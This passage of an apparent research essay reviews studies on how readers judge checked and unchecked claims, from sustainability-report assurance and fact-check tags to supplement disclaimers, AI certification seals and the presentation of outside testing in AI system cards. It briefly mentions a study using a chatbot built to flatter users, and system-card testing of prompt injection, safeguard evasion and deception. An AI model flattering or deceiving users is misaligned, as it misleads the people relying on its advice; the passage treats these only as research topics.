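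An accountant may also check some figures in a sustainability report thoroughly (reasonable assurance) and give others only a light review (limited assurance). In a survey the accounting firm KPMG published in 2013, about 8% of the checked reports worldwide combined the two. System cards can similarly mix levels of checking if one outsider reruns a test and another only reads the company's account of it.

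Sheldon (2016), in *User Perceptions of CSR Disclosure Credibility with Reasonable, Limited and Hybrid Assurances*, tested how readers respond to different levels of assurance on corporate social responsibility (CSR) disclosures. The participants were Americans who had bought shares in the past year, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They read four measures of greenhouse gas emissions from a fictional drinks company, whose performance was about 60% better than the industry average, equal to it or about 60% worse. An accountant gave reasonable assurance on all four measures, limited assurance on all four, or reasonable assurance on two and limited on the other two. The mixed reports came in two versions, which presented the two levels of assurance in opposite orders.

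Readers found the emissions figures about equally credible in all four reports. The average ratings ran from 1.67 to 1.91 on a seven-point scale, with the two mixed reports at 1.67 and 1.74, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

Sheldon excluded nearly half of the 734 participants for getting basic facts wrong about a short assurance report on four numbers. When asked whether the accountant had provided the same level of checking on all four measures, 246 answered incorrectly. Another 102 got that right but failed a question about how many methods of checking the accountant had described. Some of those excluded had read a report with limited assurance throughout, rather than a mixed one. That report mentions the more thorough kind of check to explain that the accountant did not perform it, which may have confused them.

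After further exclusions, such as people who misjudged how the company compared with its industry, 259 participants remained. Researchers commonly exclude inattentive readers when studying how people react to something they have noticed, but those exclusions are the relevant result for whether readers notice it at all.

After the exclusions, the null result comes from the roughly one third of participants who had understood the accountant's report best. They could say whether the levels of checking differed, and they still found the figures about equally credible. Knowing who had checked what, and how thoroughly, apparently did not lead them to adjust their belief. But each combination of checking and performance had only 17 to 30 people, so the study could have missed modest adjustments.

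Sheldon also asked readers how reliable they found the statements in the report as a whole. Here the level of assurance did seem to matter, but the direction depended on the company's emissions. When emissions were low, readers found the report more reliable with limited assurance (2.12) than with reasonable assurance (1.56). When emissions were high, the order reversed, with 1.29 for limited and 2.05 for reasonable. One possible reason is that a limited assurance report states that a fuller examination exists. Readers may conclude that a company they approve of didn't need one and that a company they disapprove of avoided one. But Sheldon had predicted something else and arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, so it is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

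### How much confidence a light check deserves

Experiments on whether readers can tell limited from reasonable assurance have had mixed results. Baier and colleagues describe one from 2003 in which shareholders could tell them apart, and one from 2009 in which 126 master's students could not. Neither result shows how much readers' confidence should differ between the two levels.

Bhaskar and colleagues gave MBA students and experienced auditors the same disclosure about a company's water management, with either limited or reasonable assurance, and asked how confident they were that it was fairly stated. The auditors had worked in the field for 8.7 years on average and had experience with sustainability checks or at least some comfort with them.

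The students had less confidence in the disclosure under limited assurance than under reasonable assurance, so they did distinguish the two levels. But they did not lower their confidence enough. They agreed with the auditors under reasonable assurance but were significantly more confident than the auditors under limited assurance.

Auditors are an imperfect benchmark. They know how little work a limited assurance engagement involves, but they also answer for their clients' errors, which may make them cautious, and their firms earn more from reasonable assurance. KPMG helped to fund the study. Auditors and students agreed under reasonable assurance, which answers part of this objection. If auditors were simply more pessimistic than students, or students more trusting, the gap should have appeared at both levels of assurance. It appeared only under limited assurance, where the checker had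 done less work than an outsider might imagine.

The students, but not the auditors, also thought managers were more credible on sustainability when the managers had chosen reasonable assurance. This could plausibly lead to credibility spillover, but Bhaskar and colleagues measured confidence in only a single checked disclosure, so their experiment doesn't show whether spillover occurred.

The method would work well for system cards. An experimenter could ask the outside testers and the card's readers how confident they are in a result the testers reviewed, then compare the answers.

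### Readers who assume that somebody checked

All these experiments use a report without an assurance statement as the baseline, on the assumption that readers know they have only the company's word. Sheldon made a similar assumption, that many American readers would not know anyone could check emissions figures, and then tested it on an additional group.

These 94 participants read the drinks company's figures without any accountant's report. When Sheldon asked to what extent somebody had verified the figures, 82 chose an answer above "no verification", and 69 chose the middle of the scale or higher. When asked whom the company would hire to verify its emissions, 77 named an environmental consultant and only seven named an accountant or auditor.

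The question was leading, because "to what extent" suggests that there was some verification, and the seven-point scale had one answer for none and six for some. A plain question with a "don't know" option would surely have produced a lower figure. Still, when asked a separate yes-or-no question, 75 of the 94 said they would expect a company to have such information verified by a third party. Many readers seem to think that someone outside the company has checked published figures of this kind, whether or not the company says so.

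If so, part of the apparent spillover from checked to unchecked claims may be a belief that readers already held. That belief may also explain some of the errors that Hodge's students made on paper. An experimenter can test for it by asking the control group the same question about who checked what, which Sheldon did and most others did not.

If readers assume that unchecked reports have been checked, experiments would also understate the value of outside checks. Baier and colleagues found that an assurance report added almost nothing to the credibility of ABC's claims, but some of their control group may already have given the company credit for a check that never took place. Sheldon's own data fit this explanation, since participants who saw no accountant's report found the company's statements about as reliable as participants who saw one with reasonable assurance, whether its emissions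 were low or high.

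## Fact-check labels and the headlines left without one

Many of Sheldon's participants thought someone had verified emissions figures that carried no sign of a check. On social media, labels on some items can create a similar belief about items without them. In December 2016, Facebook began to tag stories as "Disputed" when outside fact-checkers had debunked them. Fact-checkers can't check everything, so many false stories had no tag, and users could easily suppose that those stories had passed a check. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) is named for the resulting rise in belief in untagged headlines.

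### Why a missing tag is evidence

Even a reader who reasons clearly can show this rise. Pennycook and colleagues model a reader who starts with some belief that a headline is true, has an idea of how many headlines fact-checkers examine and how often they get one wrong, and uses Bayes' rule to update that belief after seeing a tag or no tag.

Take 100 headlines, 50 true and 50 false. Fact-checkers examine 40 of them, 20 of each kind, make no mistakes, and tag only the false ones. That leaves 80 untagged headlines, of which 50 are true, and

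50 / 80 = 0.625.

A reader who knows the procedure should raise the probability that an untagged headline is true from 50% to 62.5%, even though nobody has checked 60 of the 80 untagged headlines. If the fact-checkers also tag the 20 true headlines they examined, only the 60 unchecked headlines remain untagged. Of these, 30 are true, so the probability returns to 50%.

More generally, if a share *p* of headlines is true and fact-checkers examine a share *c*, an untagged headline is true with probability *p* / (1 − *c*(1 − *p*)). If half of the headlines are true, this probability is 51.3% when fact-checkers examine one headline in twenty and 90.9% when they examine nine in ten. Mistakes weaken the effect. If the fact-checkers are wrong 10% of the time, the 62.5% becomes 60%, and it falls to 50% only if they do no better than chance.

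Tags help a reader who has accurate beliefs about the fact-checking. In the example, belief in 20 of the 50 false headlines drops to zero and belief in the other 30 rises to 62.5%, so average belief in false headlines falls from 50% to 37.5%. But tags can mislead readers who overestimate how much fact-checkers examine. Someone who assumes 40% when the true figure is 5% will still believe untagged headlines at 62.5%. Because almost none of the false headlines have a tag, average belief in them rises from 50% to about 59%.

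### Two experiments with political headlines

For their first study, Pennycook and colleagues recruited 5,271 Americans through Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2017. Each person rated the accuracy of 24 political headlines in Facebook's format, 12 true and 12 fabricated. The control group saw no tags, while the other group saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" under six of the false headlines.

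On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rating rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines without a tag, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is tiny. People actually answered on a four-point scale, where a gain of 0.009 equals about one rating in 37 moving up one step.

The researchers also asked some of the people who had seen tags how they interpreted the untagged headlines. In this group, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified them, and only about half said that nobody had checked them yet. The belief that untagged headlines had been verified was therefore much more common than its small effect on the ratings would suggest. Perhaps people who held this belief seldom thought of it while rating a particular headline. The free-text answers suggested that many people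 had not noticed or understood the tags.

The second study, in February 2019, stamped the word "FALSE" in red across the picture, a warning that was hard to miss. The 1,568 participants all used social media and were open to sharing political content. Each saw 16 false and 16 true headlines and said whether they would consider sharing them. One group saw no stamps, another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines, and a third saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines and "TRUE" on 12 of the true ones.

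| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

When only "FALSE" stamps were used, willingness to share an unstamped false headline rose by 6.4 percentage points. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the rise, as the model predicts. Willingness to share unstamped headlines also fell slightly below the control group's level, which the model doesn't predict. Pennycook and colleagues take this as a sign that people consider more than accuracy when they decide what to share. For example, someone who fears looking foolish in front of friends might avoid sharing a headline with no stamp when others have one. The study didn't measure belief, so belief may not have fallen at all.

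The same follow-up question got a bigger response this time. In the group with "FALSE" stamps only, 38.3% thought that the unstamped headlines had passed a check. The instructions had told everyone that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined 75% of the headlines, and had told this group that headlines found to be true would carry no stamp. By those rules, about 12 of the 20 unstamped headlines each person saw had passed a check, so the 38.3% isn't quite a misclassification rate. The best answer was that some had passed and some hadn't, which the questionnaire didn't offer but 6.3% of the group wrote in.

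In the group with both stamps, every unstamped headline was unchecked, and the instructions also explained this. Still, 16.0% wrongly answered that the unstamped headlines had passed, though some were probably guessing. This error rate is useful for designing labels because the readers had a complete set of marks and had been told what a missing mark meant.

In both studies, the rise for untagged headlines was roughly a third as large as the fall for tagged ones. Pennycook and colleagues warn that tags could therefore do more harm than good if fewer than a third of false headlines get one. Based on the averages for false headlines, the break-even point is about 21% in the first study and 32% in the second. Both figures assume that the rise stays the same size when tags become rare. The researchers acknowledge that it should shrink if readers realise how little fact-checkers examine, but a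 user scrolling through a feed has no obvious way to find that out.

### Later experiments, including labels on AI images

Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, report a similar experiment from May 2017 with 2,994 participants. Those in the tagged groups saw six false headlines, four of them marked either "Disputed" or "Rated false". Belief in the two unmarked headlines rose by 0.02 points on a four-point scale when the others were marked "Disputed" and by 0.04 points when they were marked "Rated false", but neither rise was distinguishable from zero.

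The rise for false headlines in Pennycook and colleagues' first study comes to about 0.03 points on the same scale. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have detected a rise that small with only two untagged false headlines per person, so their results don't show that the effect failed to replicate. Their tags lowered belief in the tagged headlines by 0.24 and 0.34 points. The rise for untagged headlines was about a tenth of that fall rather than a third, though the margin of error also allows a third.

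They also tested a general warning about misleading articles, which lowered belief in true headlines by 0.12 points. Warnings can evidently make people suspicious of all headlines, which works against the implied truth effect. An experiment that measures only the combined effect can't separate the two.

More recent work concerns labels on AI-generated pictures. China and the European Union's AI Act require such labels, but labeling some pictures may make unlabeled ones look more authentic. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, tested this by showing 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images had a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants judged whether the event in each picture had really happened.

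Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the labelled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, while that of unlabelled images rose by 0.019. When Pawelczyk and colleagues separated the unlabelled images by type, the rise was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for AI images, and only the rise for real photographs was statistically significant. That rise is an improvement, because the events they show did happen. A rise for unlabelled AI images would be harmful, but the study was too small to establish one or to show that the two rises differ.

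In two experiments with 11,044 respondents in total, reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, labelling only some of the AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* reports that labels had almost no total effect on how participants judged unlabelled AI images. It explains this by two opposing effects, with labels implying that the other images were authentic but also making participants more sceptical in general. This explanation fits what happened with Clayton and colleagues' general warning, but it is harder to prove than the total effect because an experimenter can randomise who sees a label but not who becomes sceptical.

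In all of these image studies, readers judged roughly what the label was about. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), the labels were about the pictures, but the 1,354 participants in the US and the EU judged the claims that accompanied them in 24 social media posts. True and false claims appeared equally often with human-made and AI-made pictures, so a picture's origin did not indicate whether the claim was true.

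People used the picture labels to judge the claims anyway. When labels were present, participants were more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made pictures and to reject true claims that came with AI-made ones. Their overall ability to tell true claims from false ones fell from 0.47 to 0.41 on a measure where zero means guessing, a barely statistically significant drop. Outside the experiment, AI pictures may accompany falsehoods more often than photographs do, so the habit may be reasonable. But Höltervennhoff and colleagues have shown that a missing label can make people more likely to believe a claim the label never covered. Similarly, an audit made a useless profit figure look useful to participants in Anderson and colleagues' study.

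### What an unmarked claim in a system card means

Fact-checkers label the headlines that fail a check, whereas system cards mostly mark the results that outsiders tested, by naming the institute or firm beside them. The other results in a system card aren't labelled false, so a missing label means something different there than it does on a headline.

In a hypothetical card of 100 claims, half are true. An outsider checks 40 of them without error, and the developer marks the 20 that pass. If the 20 that fail stay in the card unmarked, only 30 of the 80 unmarked claims are true, or 37.5%. If the developer deletes the failures, 30 of the 60 unmarked claims are true, so the probability stays at 50%. A missing mark is therefore a reason to believe a claim less when the failures stay in the card, and makes no difference when they are deleted.

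Readers may still have another reason to believe unmarked claims more, which headline experiments are badly suited to detect. One developer writes a whole system card, so a passed check on one claim can be evidence about the others, as in the earlier calculation with careful and careless developers. Headlines come from many sources, so a "TRUE" stamp on a newspaper's report is very weak evidence about a story from an unrelated website. The small effects in these experiments therefore don't show that spillover in a system card would be small.

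Pennycook and colleagues did not include a group that saw only "TRUE" stamps, which would have been closest to the way a card marks outside tests. Unstamped headlines fared worse in their third group, the nearest match, but those readers also saw 12 headlines stamped "FALSE". Baier and colleagues used green ticks to mark only what an accountant had checked, but their students rated the whole report, not the unticked topics.

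The implied truth effect could appear in a card in its original form if the developer attaches warnings to some results. Suppose the developer labels three scores as preliminary and from internal tests only. A reader may well infer that outside testers confirmed the other scores, when the developer added the label only where staff had doubts. The three caveats, though honest, would then raise belief in dozens of results that have no better support. The developer could avoid this by marking the source of every result or by stating in the card what a missing label means.

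Labels also need explaining. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that readers rated headlines with an unexplained AI label lower because they assumed AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. Readers who were told that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft did not rate the headlines lower. Similarly, readers might assume that an unexplained "externally tested" label refers to the most thorough kind of check, even if the outside reviewer only read the developer's account of the test.

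## Disclaimers on food supplements and certificates on AI products

An AI company could avoid such misreadings by writing "nobody outside the company has checked this" beside every developer claim. American food supplements have carried a similar notice for three decades, and researchers have studied how shoppers interpret it. Evidence on certificates, which show that somebody has checked, is newer, and some of it concerns AI products.

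### The notice on American supplements

A supplement label can carry some claims that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed and others that it hasn't. An FDA lawyer explained the difference at an agency meeting in 2005. A health claim links a food to a disease, as in "may reduce the risk of heart disease", and the FDA must review it before it appears on a label. A structure/function claim only describes an effect on the body, such as helping to build strong bones.

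The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 allows structure/function claims on two conditions. The company must have evidence that the claim is truthful and not misleading, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes, and the label must carry a disclaimer in bold type. The disclaimer begins, "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration," and adds that the product is not meant to treat or prevent disease.

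FDA rules require companies to print the disclaimer right beside the claim or to link the two with a symbol such as an asterisk. The disclaimer must also appear on every panel of the label that has such a claim. In December 2025 the agency announced that it would not enforce the panel requirement, and admitted that it had rarely, if ever, enforced it. Its *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025) gives clutter and cost as reasons for a likely change to the rule. Companies must still print the disclaimer somewhere on the label and link every claim to it.

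The supplement industry wanted this change partly because of lawsuits. In *CRN Applauds FDA Clarification on DSHEA Disclaimer After Years of Industry Advocacy*, the Council for Responsible Nutrition, a trade association, complains of class actions against companies that hadn't repeated the disclaimer on every panel. In May 2026 the association asked the FDA for a fast-track rule that would require only one boxed disclaimer on one panel, according to *CRN Files Citizen Petition Urging FDA to Clarify DSHEA Disclaimer Placement* (2026). A shopper who reads "supports heart health*" on the front would have to turn the bottle around to learn what the asterisk means.

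### Who notices the disclaimer and who believes it

Just under half of American adults seem to think that the government approves supplements. In a survey of 3,500 adults, 48.8% of supplement users and 45% of non-users wrongly agreed that products such as weight-loss supplements need government approval for effectiveness before sale. The true share may be lower, because people tend to agree with statements in surveys. Still, users were no better informed than non-users, although they had presumably handled far more bottles with the disclaimer.

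The survey is the largest in a review of 11 studies by Kesselheim and colleagues (2015), which Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact* summarises. Consumers mostly didn't notice the disclaimer or said it didn't change their view of the product. In experiments, people who saw a product with the disclaimer judged it about the same as people who saw it without. Many people still believed that the FDA had evaluated a product after seeing a notice that it hadn't. According to the trade magazine MM&M, many consumers dismissed the notice as a legal formality to protect the company. The share of shoppers who notice it in a store is hard to estimate but probably lower than in experiments, where people have little to look at besides the label.

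MM&M also reports that news of FDA approval made people think a product was safer. Suppose half of shoppers believe that the FDA has approved a pill and rate its safety at 6 out of 7, while the other half believe that it hasn't and rate it at 4, for an average of 5. News of approval would raise the average to 6, and a disclaimer that everyone read and believed would lower it to 4. Researchers found that news of approval raised ratings, but they didn't find that the disclaimer lowered them. Many shoppers probably skip the disclaimer or don't believe it. If it had no effect because shoppers already knew that nobody had evaluated the claim, far fewer of them should have given the wrong answer in the survey.

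*Evidence on the effects of mandatory disclaimers in advertising* (Green and Armstrong, 2012) describes two experiments by Mason, Scammon and Fang (2007) that help to distinguish a label people don't read from one they read and disregard. In the first, 78 supplement users judged an invented energy supplement. A warning about heart attacks and strokes made them think the product was less safe and more effective, while the FDA disclaimer made no difference. The second experiment, with 199 people and a diet supplement, had the same outcome, except that people who already used supplements thought better of the product when it carried the disclaimer. Samples this small could easily miss a modest effect. But the warning changed people's views, so they evidently read the label, and the disclaimer's wording must be at least part of the problem.

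Readers' existing beliefs also affect how they respond to a disclaimer. Nutraceuticals World (2006) reports on a study of 359 people by the marketing professors Karen France and Paula Bone. People who thought supplements worked looked for claims that confirmed this and found reasons to doubt disclaimers that contradicted it. A reader who already admires an AI company might likewise doubt a "not externally checked" label.

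### Claims that readers strengthen on their own

Shoppers also read more into supplement claims than the law allows companies to state, and the disclaimer has to counter this. Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025), in *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, showed 2,239 American adults one of four labels for fish oil. With no health claim on the label, 53.9% thought the product would probably lower the risk of a heart attack. The figure was 62.5% with "supports heart health", a claim that needs no FDA review, and 60.3% with wording that the FDA permits for fish oil, which names heart disease and adds, in small print on the back, that the research is not conclusive. People believed the unreviewed claim about as much as the reviewed one.

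The differences came from people who didn't take fish oil. The label made no significant difference among regular users, presumably because they had already made up their minds. Assadourian and colleagues then invented a supplement, Viadin H, which nobody could already have an opinion about, and showed it to another 2,164 people. About 40% of those who saw a heart-related phrase thought it would help to prevent heart attacks, compared with about 20% of those who saw a brain-related phrase. Nothing on the brain labels supported that answer, so some people were probably clicking at random, which is a reason for caution with surveys of this kind.

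These experiments tested the claims and not the disclaimer, but they show that an accurate disclaimer can leave a larger error uncorrected. A shopper who learns that nobody evaluated "supports heart health" may still read it as a claim that the product prevents heart attacks. Likewise, telling readers that a refusal score is unverified does not correct those who take the score to mean that the model is safe.

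### Contrary findings on disclaimers

Some wordings work better than others. Research published by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, found that qualifying language can considerably change consumers' views of how certain the science is. But none of the disclaimers tested made people see that the evidence was seriously limited. People may also misunderstand what such language refers to. *Qualified Health Claim Language affects Purchase Intentions for Green Tea Products* cites earlier research in which most American consumers mistook a statement about the strength of the evidence for one about the quality of the product.

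Green and Armstrong are the most pessimistic. They reviewed 18 experiments on government-mandated messages and write in their abstract that the messages increased confusion in all of them. Their own descriptions of the experiments don't support this. In one experiment, 600 doctors and pharmacists saw an advertisement for a drug company that shared part of its name with another firm. A disclaimer reduced wrong answers about whether the two were related from 58% to 46%. In another, 1,471 people looked at football jerseys, some marked as not authorised by the National Football League, and the mark had no meaningful effect on confusion. Green and Armstrong oppose mandatory disclaimers on principle, as an infringement of free speech, so their count deserves some caution, and the individual experiments are more useful than the total.

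Several of those experiments measured something close to negative credibility spillover. After 58 people saw an advertisement correcting a false claim about one of a firm's products, they lowered their ratings of the firm's unrelated products. In five further experiments with 961 people in total, a correction made people less receptive to later advertising for a different product from the same firm and to advertising from an unrelated firm that sold something similar. An admission that a claim was false is much stronger than a notice that nobody evaluated it, which may explain why corrections affect how people judge other claims, while disclaimers often have no effect even on the claims they cover.

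A disclaimer on one option can also make an option without one look better. Green and Armstrong ran an experiment for a court case in Florida, where dentists who advertised a certain credential in implant dentistry had to add that the official dental bodies did not recognise it. They showed 317 people advertisements for two dentists, one with the credential and one with no implant qualifications. The share who would recommend the unqualified dentist was 13% when the rival's advertisement had no disclaimer and 21% when it carried the Florida disclaimer. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight, so the result is only suggestive. But it fits the implied truth effect, since only the dentist with the credential had to carry a disclaimer.

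*Regulation of Food Supplements and Pharmacists' Responsibility in Professional Practice* describes a study of weight-loss supplements in which 53.6% displayed the FDA disclaimer. The products without it tended to make more nutrient claims, which don't require the disclaimer, and some companies may have broken the rule. A shopper might wrongly conclude that the FDA had evaluated these products.

Researchers have begun to test warning labels on AI products too. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. A label disclosing only that they were talking to an AI had no detectable effect. Labels that disclosed the flattery slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their opinion of its objectivity, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations, and had limited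 effect on how far its advice swayed them. Readers of a system card could similarly find the developer a little less credible but still believe its numbers. Experiments should therefore measure what readers conclude about the model as well as how much they trust the card.

### Seals and certificates on AI systems

Early results on certificates were encouraging. For *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed a representative sample of 302. A label certifying that an AI system was trustworthy raised people's trust in the system and their willingness to use it, for both trivial and serious uses. Labels were particularly good at easing worries about privacy and data protection.

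Later experiments had mixed results. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to trust in an AI system, although trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. *Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures*, an experiment with 180 people on AI in job interviews, also found that the trustworthiness of the label itself was crucial. Participants in the 2024 study had the most trouble understanding seals for formal verification, and wanted that kind the most.

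Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves in a certain way for every possible input. Testers can check an automated financial adviser's recommendations for a thousand investors, but a proof could establish that it never recommends a risky portfolio to anyone who asked for a safe one. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested whether investors care about this difference. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it to let an adviser invest.

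One group of participants got an AI adviser called FinBot with no information about its quality. A second group read that TÜV, a German testing organisation best known for inspecting cars, had certified that FinBot met standards and followed proper processes. A third read that a computer-checked proof guaranteed FinBot's results, and a fourth got a certified human adviser.

| Adviser | Trust (1–5) | Dependability (1–7) | Sense of understanding the adviser (1–5) | Average investment |
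|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no information | 3.16 | 4.43 | 2.95 | €51,673 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | 4.45 | 3.16 | €54,454 |
| FinBot, formally verified | 3.04 | 4.41 | 3.30 | €56,020 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | 4.72 | 3.25 | €59,696 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof increased trust in FinBot. With about 130 people in each group, a rise of much more than a tenth of a point is unlikely. Chance could also easily explain the differences in investment between the three versions of FinBot, on two different statistical tests. The paper's title still suggests that the proof may have been decisive for investment, because the median investment was €65,000 with the proof and €50,000 without it.

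The only clear effect was that people who read about the proof felt they understood FinBot better. They had learned almost nothing about how it works, so this feeling may be false. A long system card full of technical detail might well produce the same feeling.

In contrast, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, found that a certificate raised trust in all three experiments. Participants imagined applying for a job through a fictional AI system called MyJob, with or without a "trustworthy AI" label. The first two experiments had 128 and 232 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages. On a seven-point scale, the label raised trust in the system's competence by about one point in the first and by more than two in the second. The third experiment, with 846 people chosen to resemble the British population, is the most reliable. It also covered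 a music recommender, where less was at stake. The label raised trust in competence from 4.27 to 5.06, and the effect was about the same for both systems.

### Why the experiments disagree

Tausch and colleagues mention a theory that a label helps only when people already distrust the product. This explains little here, because trust in the unlabelled systems was just above the middle of the scale in both experiments. The issuer's reputation can't be the whole explanation either, since TÜV is well known in Germany and the foundation that certified MyJob didn't exist.

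The wording seems a better explanation. Tausch and colleagues told participants that the certificate did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly, and that the proof did not ensure that FinBot's makers had followed proper standards. De Almeida and colleagues' participants read only that a panel of experts had verified the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. If stating the limits made the difference, an AI company could prevent undeserved trust by adding one sentence about what its outside testers did not examine. But no experiment has compared the same certificate with and without its limits, and these two experiments also differ in product, country and questions.

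Differences between the comparison groups may also explain some of the disagreement. In the third MyJob experiment, people without the label read that the system "has not received a certification label", whereas Tausch and colleagues' comparison group read nothing about certificates. The MyJob statement could have lowered trust, in which case part of the 0.79-point gap is a penalty for lacking the certificate.

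Experience with a product may affect trust more than certification does. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the company OwnYourAI of a study in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations, reports that certificates raised trust and lowered vigilance before people used the system, but that these effects diminished once people had seen how reliable it was. Tausch and colleagues also found that news of a gain or loss on the investment affected trust far more than certification did. Most readers of system cards can try the model, but they won't learn much from doing so about a rare danger such as help with making a weapon, so their first impressions of the evidence for claims about such dangers may last.

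### From one certified property to others

A certificate usually covers one property, but readers may assume it covers others. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of WebTrust, a seal that accountants awarded to websites for their business and security practices. Shoppers who saw the seal expected better products. They may have misunderstood what the accountants had examined, or reasonably guessed that a careful shop sells decent goods.

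The FinBot study partly tests this with an AI product. TÜV's certificate covered standards and processes and expressly did not cover whether FinBot worked correctly. If participants had extended their trust in the standards and processes to how well FinBot worked, the certificate should have raised their ratings of its dependability, but it didn't (4.45 against 4.43). The proof, which did cover whether FinBot worked correctly, didn't raise those ratings either, so participants may have ignored both kinds of check rather than heeded the sentence about the certificate's limits.

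The MyJob label certified trustworthiness in general, so its effects cannot show that trust spreads from one property to another. Still, a result from the third experiment suggests that trust may have spread beyond what experts could check. The label also raised agreement with statements about MyJob's goodwill and integrity, such as that it "cares about my well-being", by 0.94 points. An expert panel can check software for fairness but can hardly check whether it cares about someone's well-being. De Almeida and colleagues did not test whether participants had understood the label, so it isn't clear what they thought the experts had examined.

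In the same experiment, participants also judged a second, uncertified system alongside the first. They rated the second system's competence at 3.92 when the first had the label, compared with 4.21 when neither did, and they were less willing to use it. Its goodwill ratings were also slightly lower, but chance could explain that difference. This is the reverse of the implied truth effect, because the label marked only systems that passed.

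The researchers randomised the order of the two systems, so some participants apparently judged the uncertified one before they saw any label. Because the order made no significant difference, earlier exposure to the label may not be the full explanation. Participants also read that one system had no certificate, whereas a system card seldom makes it so plain that a claim is unverified. Nothing suggested that the same developer had made both systems, but all the claims in a system card come from one developer.

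### Readers of AI documentation

Researchers have done less work on how people read documents about AI. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports interviews, mainly with AI developers. One interviewee distinguished trust in AI in general from trust in a label about a model's performance, and some worried that the technical measures on a label would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents a format that gives the source of each score in plain language. The people interviewed about it mostly liked it and thought it would save time. These opinions don't show whether readers remember which scores came from the developer.

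*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) comes closest to a reading experiment. In it, 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public used either a short card or a longer report on an AI system's risks and benefits. Part of their task was to decide whether to recommend or reject the system. In every group, people with the card finished faster on average and did better work. Developers also rated the card easier to use, at 67 on a standard usability scale against 59 for the report. So the format of a document affects how well people use it, but the experiment didn't vary whether outsiders had checked the statements.

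A search on 6 December 2026 found no experiment that shows readers a system card mixing verified claims with developer claims and measures what they believe about each. The search was a single query covering papers posted since 2025 on the preprint site arXiv, so it could easily have missed a study published elsewhere. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. The impact card materials would need little change beyond naming an outside checker for some of the statements.

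## How current system cards present outside testing

Nobody can say how often readers of a system card mistake a developer's unverified claim for a verified one until someone runs that experiment. But reading the cards shows how much work it takes to tell the two apart.

### Where the outside tests appear

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards. On page 13, Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations in-house and that outside testers examined different versions of the model, for example with and without harmlessness training. It adds that the relevant sections describe what each tester contributed.

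Readers therefore have to search the whole card for outside testing. Besides page 13, four short sections mention it in their headings. They cover the automation of AI research, attempts to defeat the cyber safeguards, prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads) and an incident during testing. Together with page 13, they fill about eight pages, or 4% of the card. The true share is probably larger, since Anthropic also mentions "partner benchmarks" in its summary of the model's life-science skills. A reader who goes straight to a single score in the middle of the card will see none of these headings.

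Anthropic seems to have kept this arrangement for Fable 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) goes through that card section by section. He places the work of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in section 2.3.6, the number "External testing" had in September. He places tests by the UK's AI Security Institute four chapters later, in section 6.5.7.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, has similar short sections, but with the tester's name in the heading. The UK institute appears under alignment and monitorability (how easily an overseer can follow what the model is doing). Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, appears once. Such a heading is a provenance label that identifies who ran the test, but not who wrote the summary beneath it.

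OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, also groups tests of dangerous capabilities by purpose. One heading covers evaluations that OpenAI used to decide whether the model had reached a given danger level, and another covers "additional informational assessments". Readers can see which results counted towards the rating, but the headings don't show who produced those results.

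The table compares the two companies. Its entries on the highlights and risk conclusion for GPT-6.2 rely on the passages reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Place of outside tests | Short sections in several chapters | Short sections on alignment and monitorability |
| Tester named in the heading | No | Yes, for GPT-6 Astra |
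| Outsiders in the opening summary | METR by name, and one unnamed "partner" | None in the seven highlights for GPT-6.2 |
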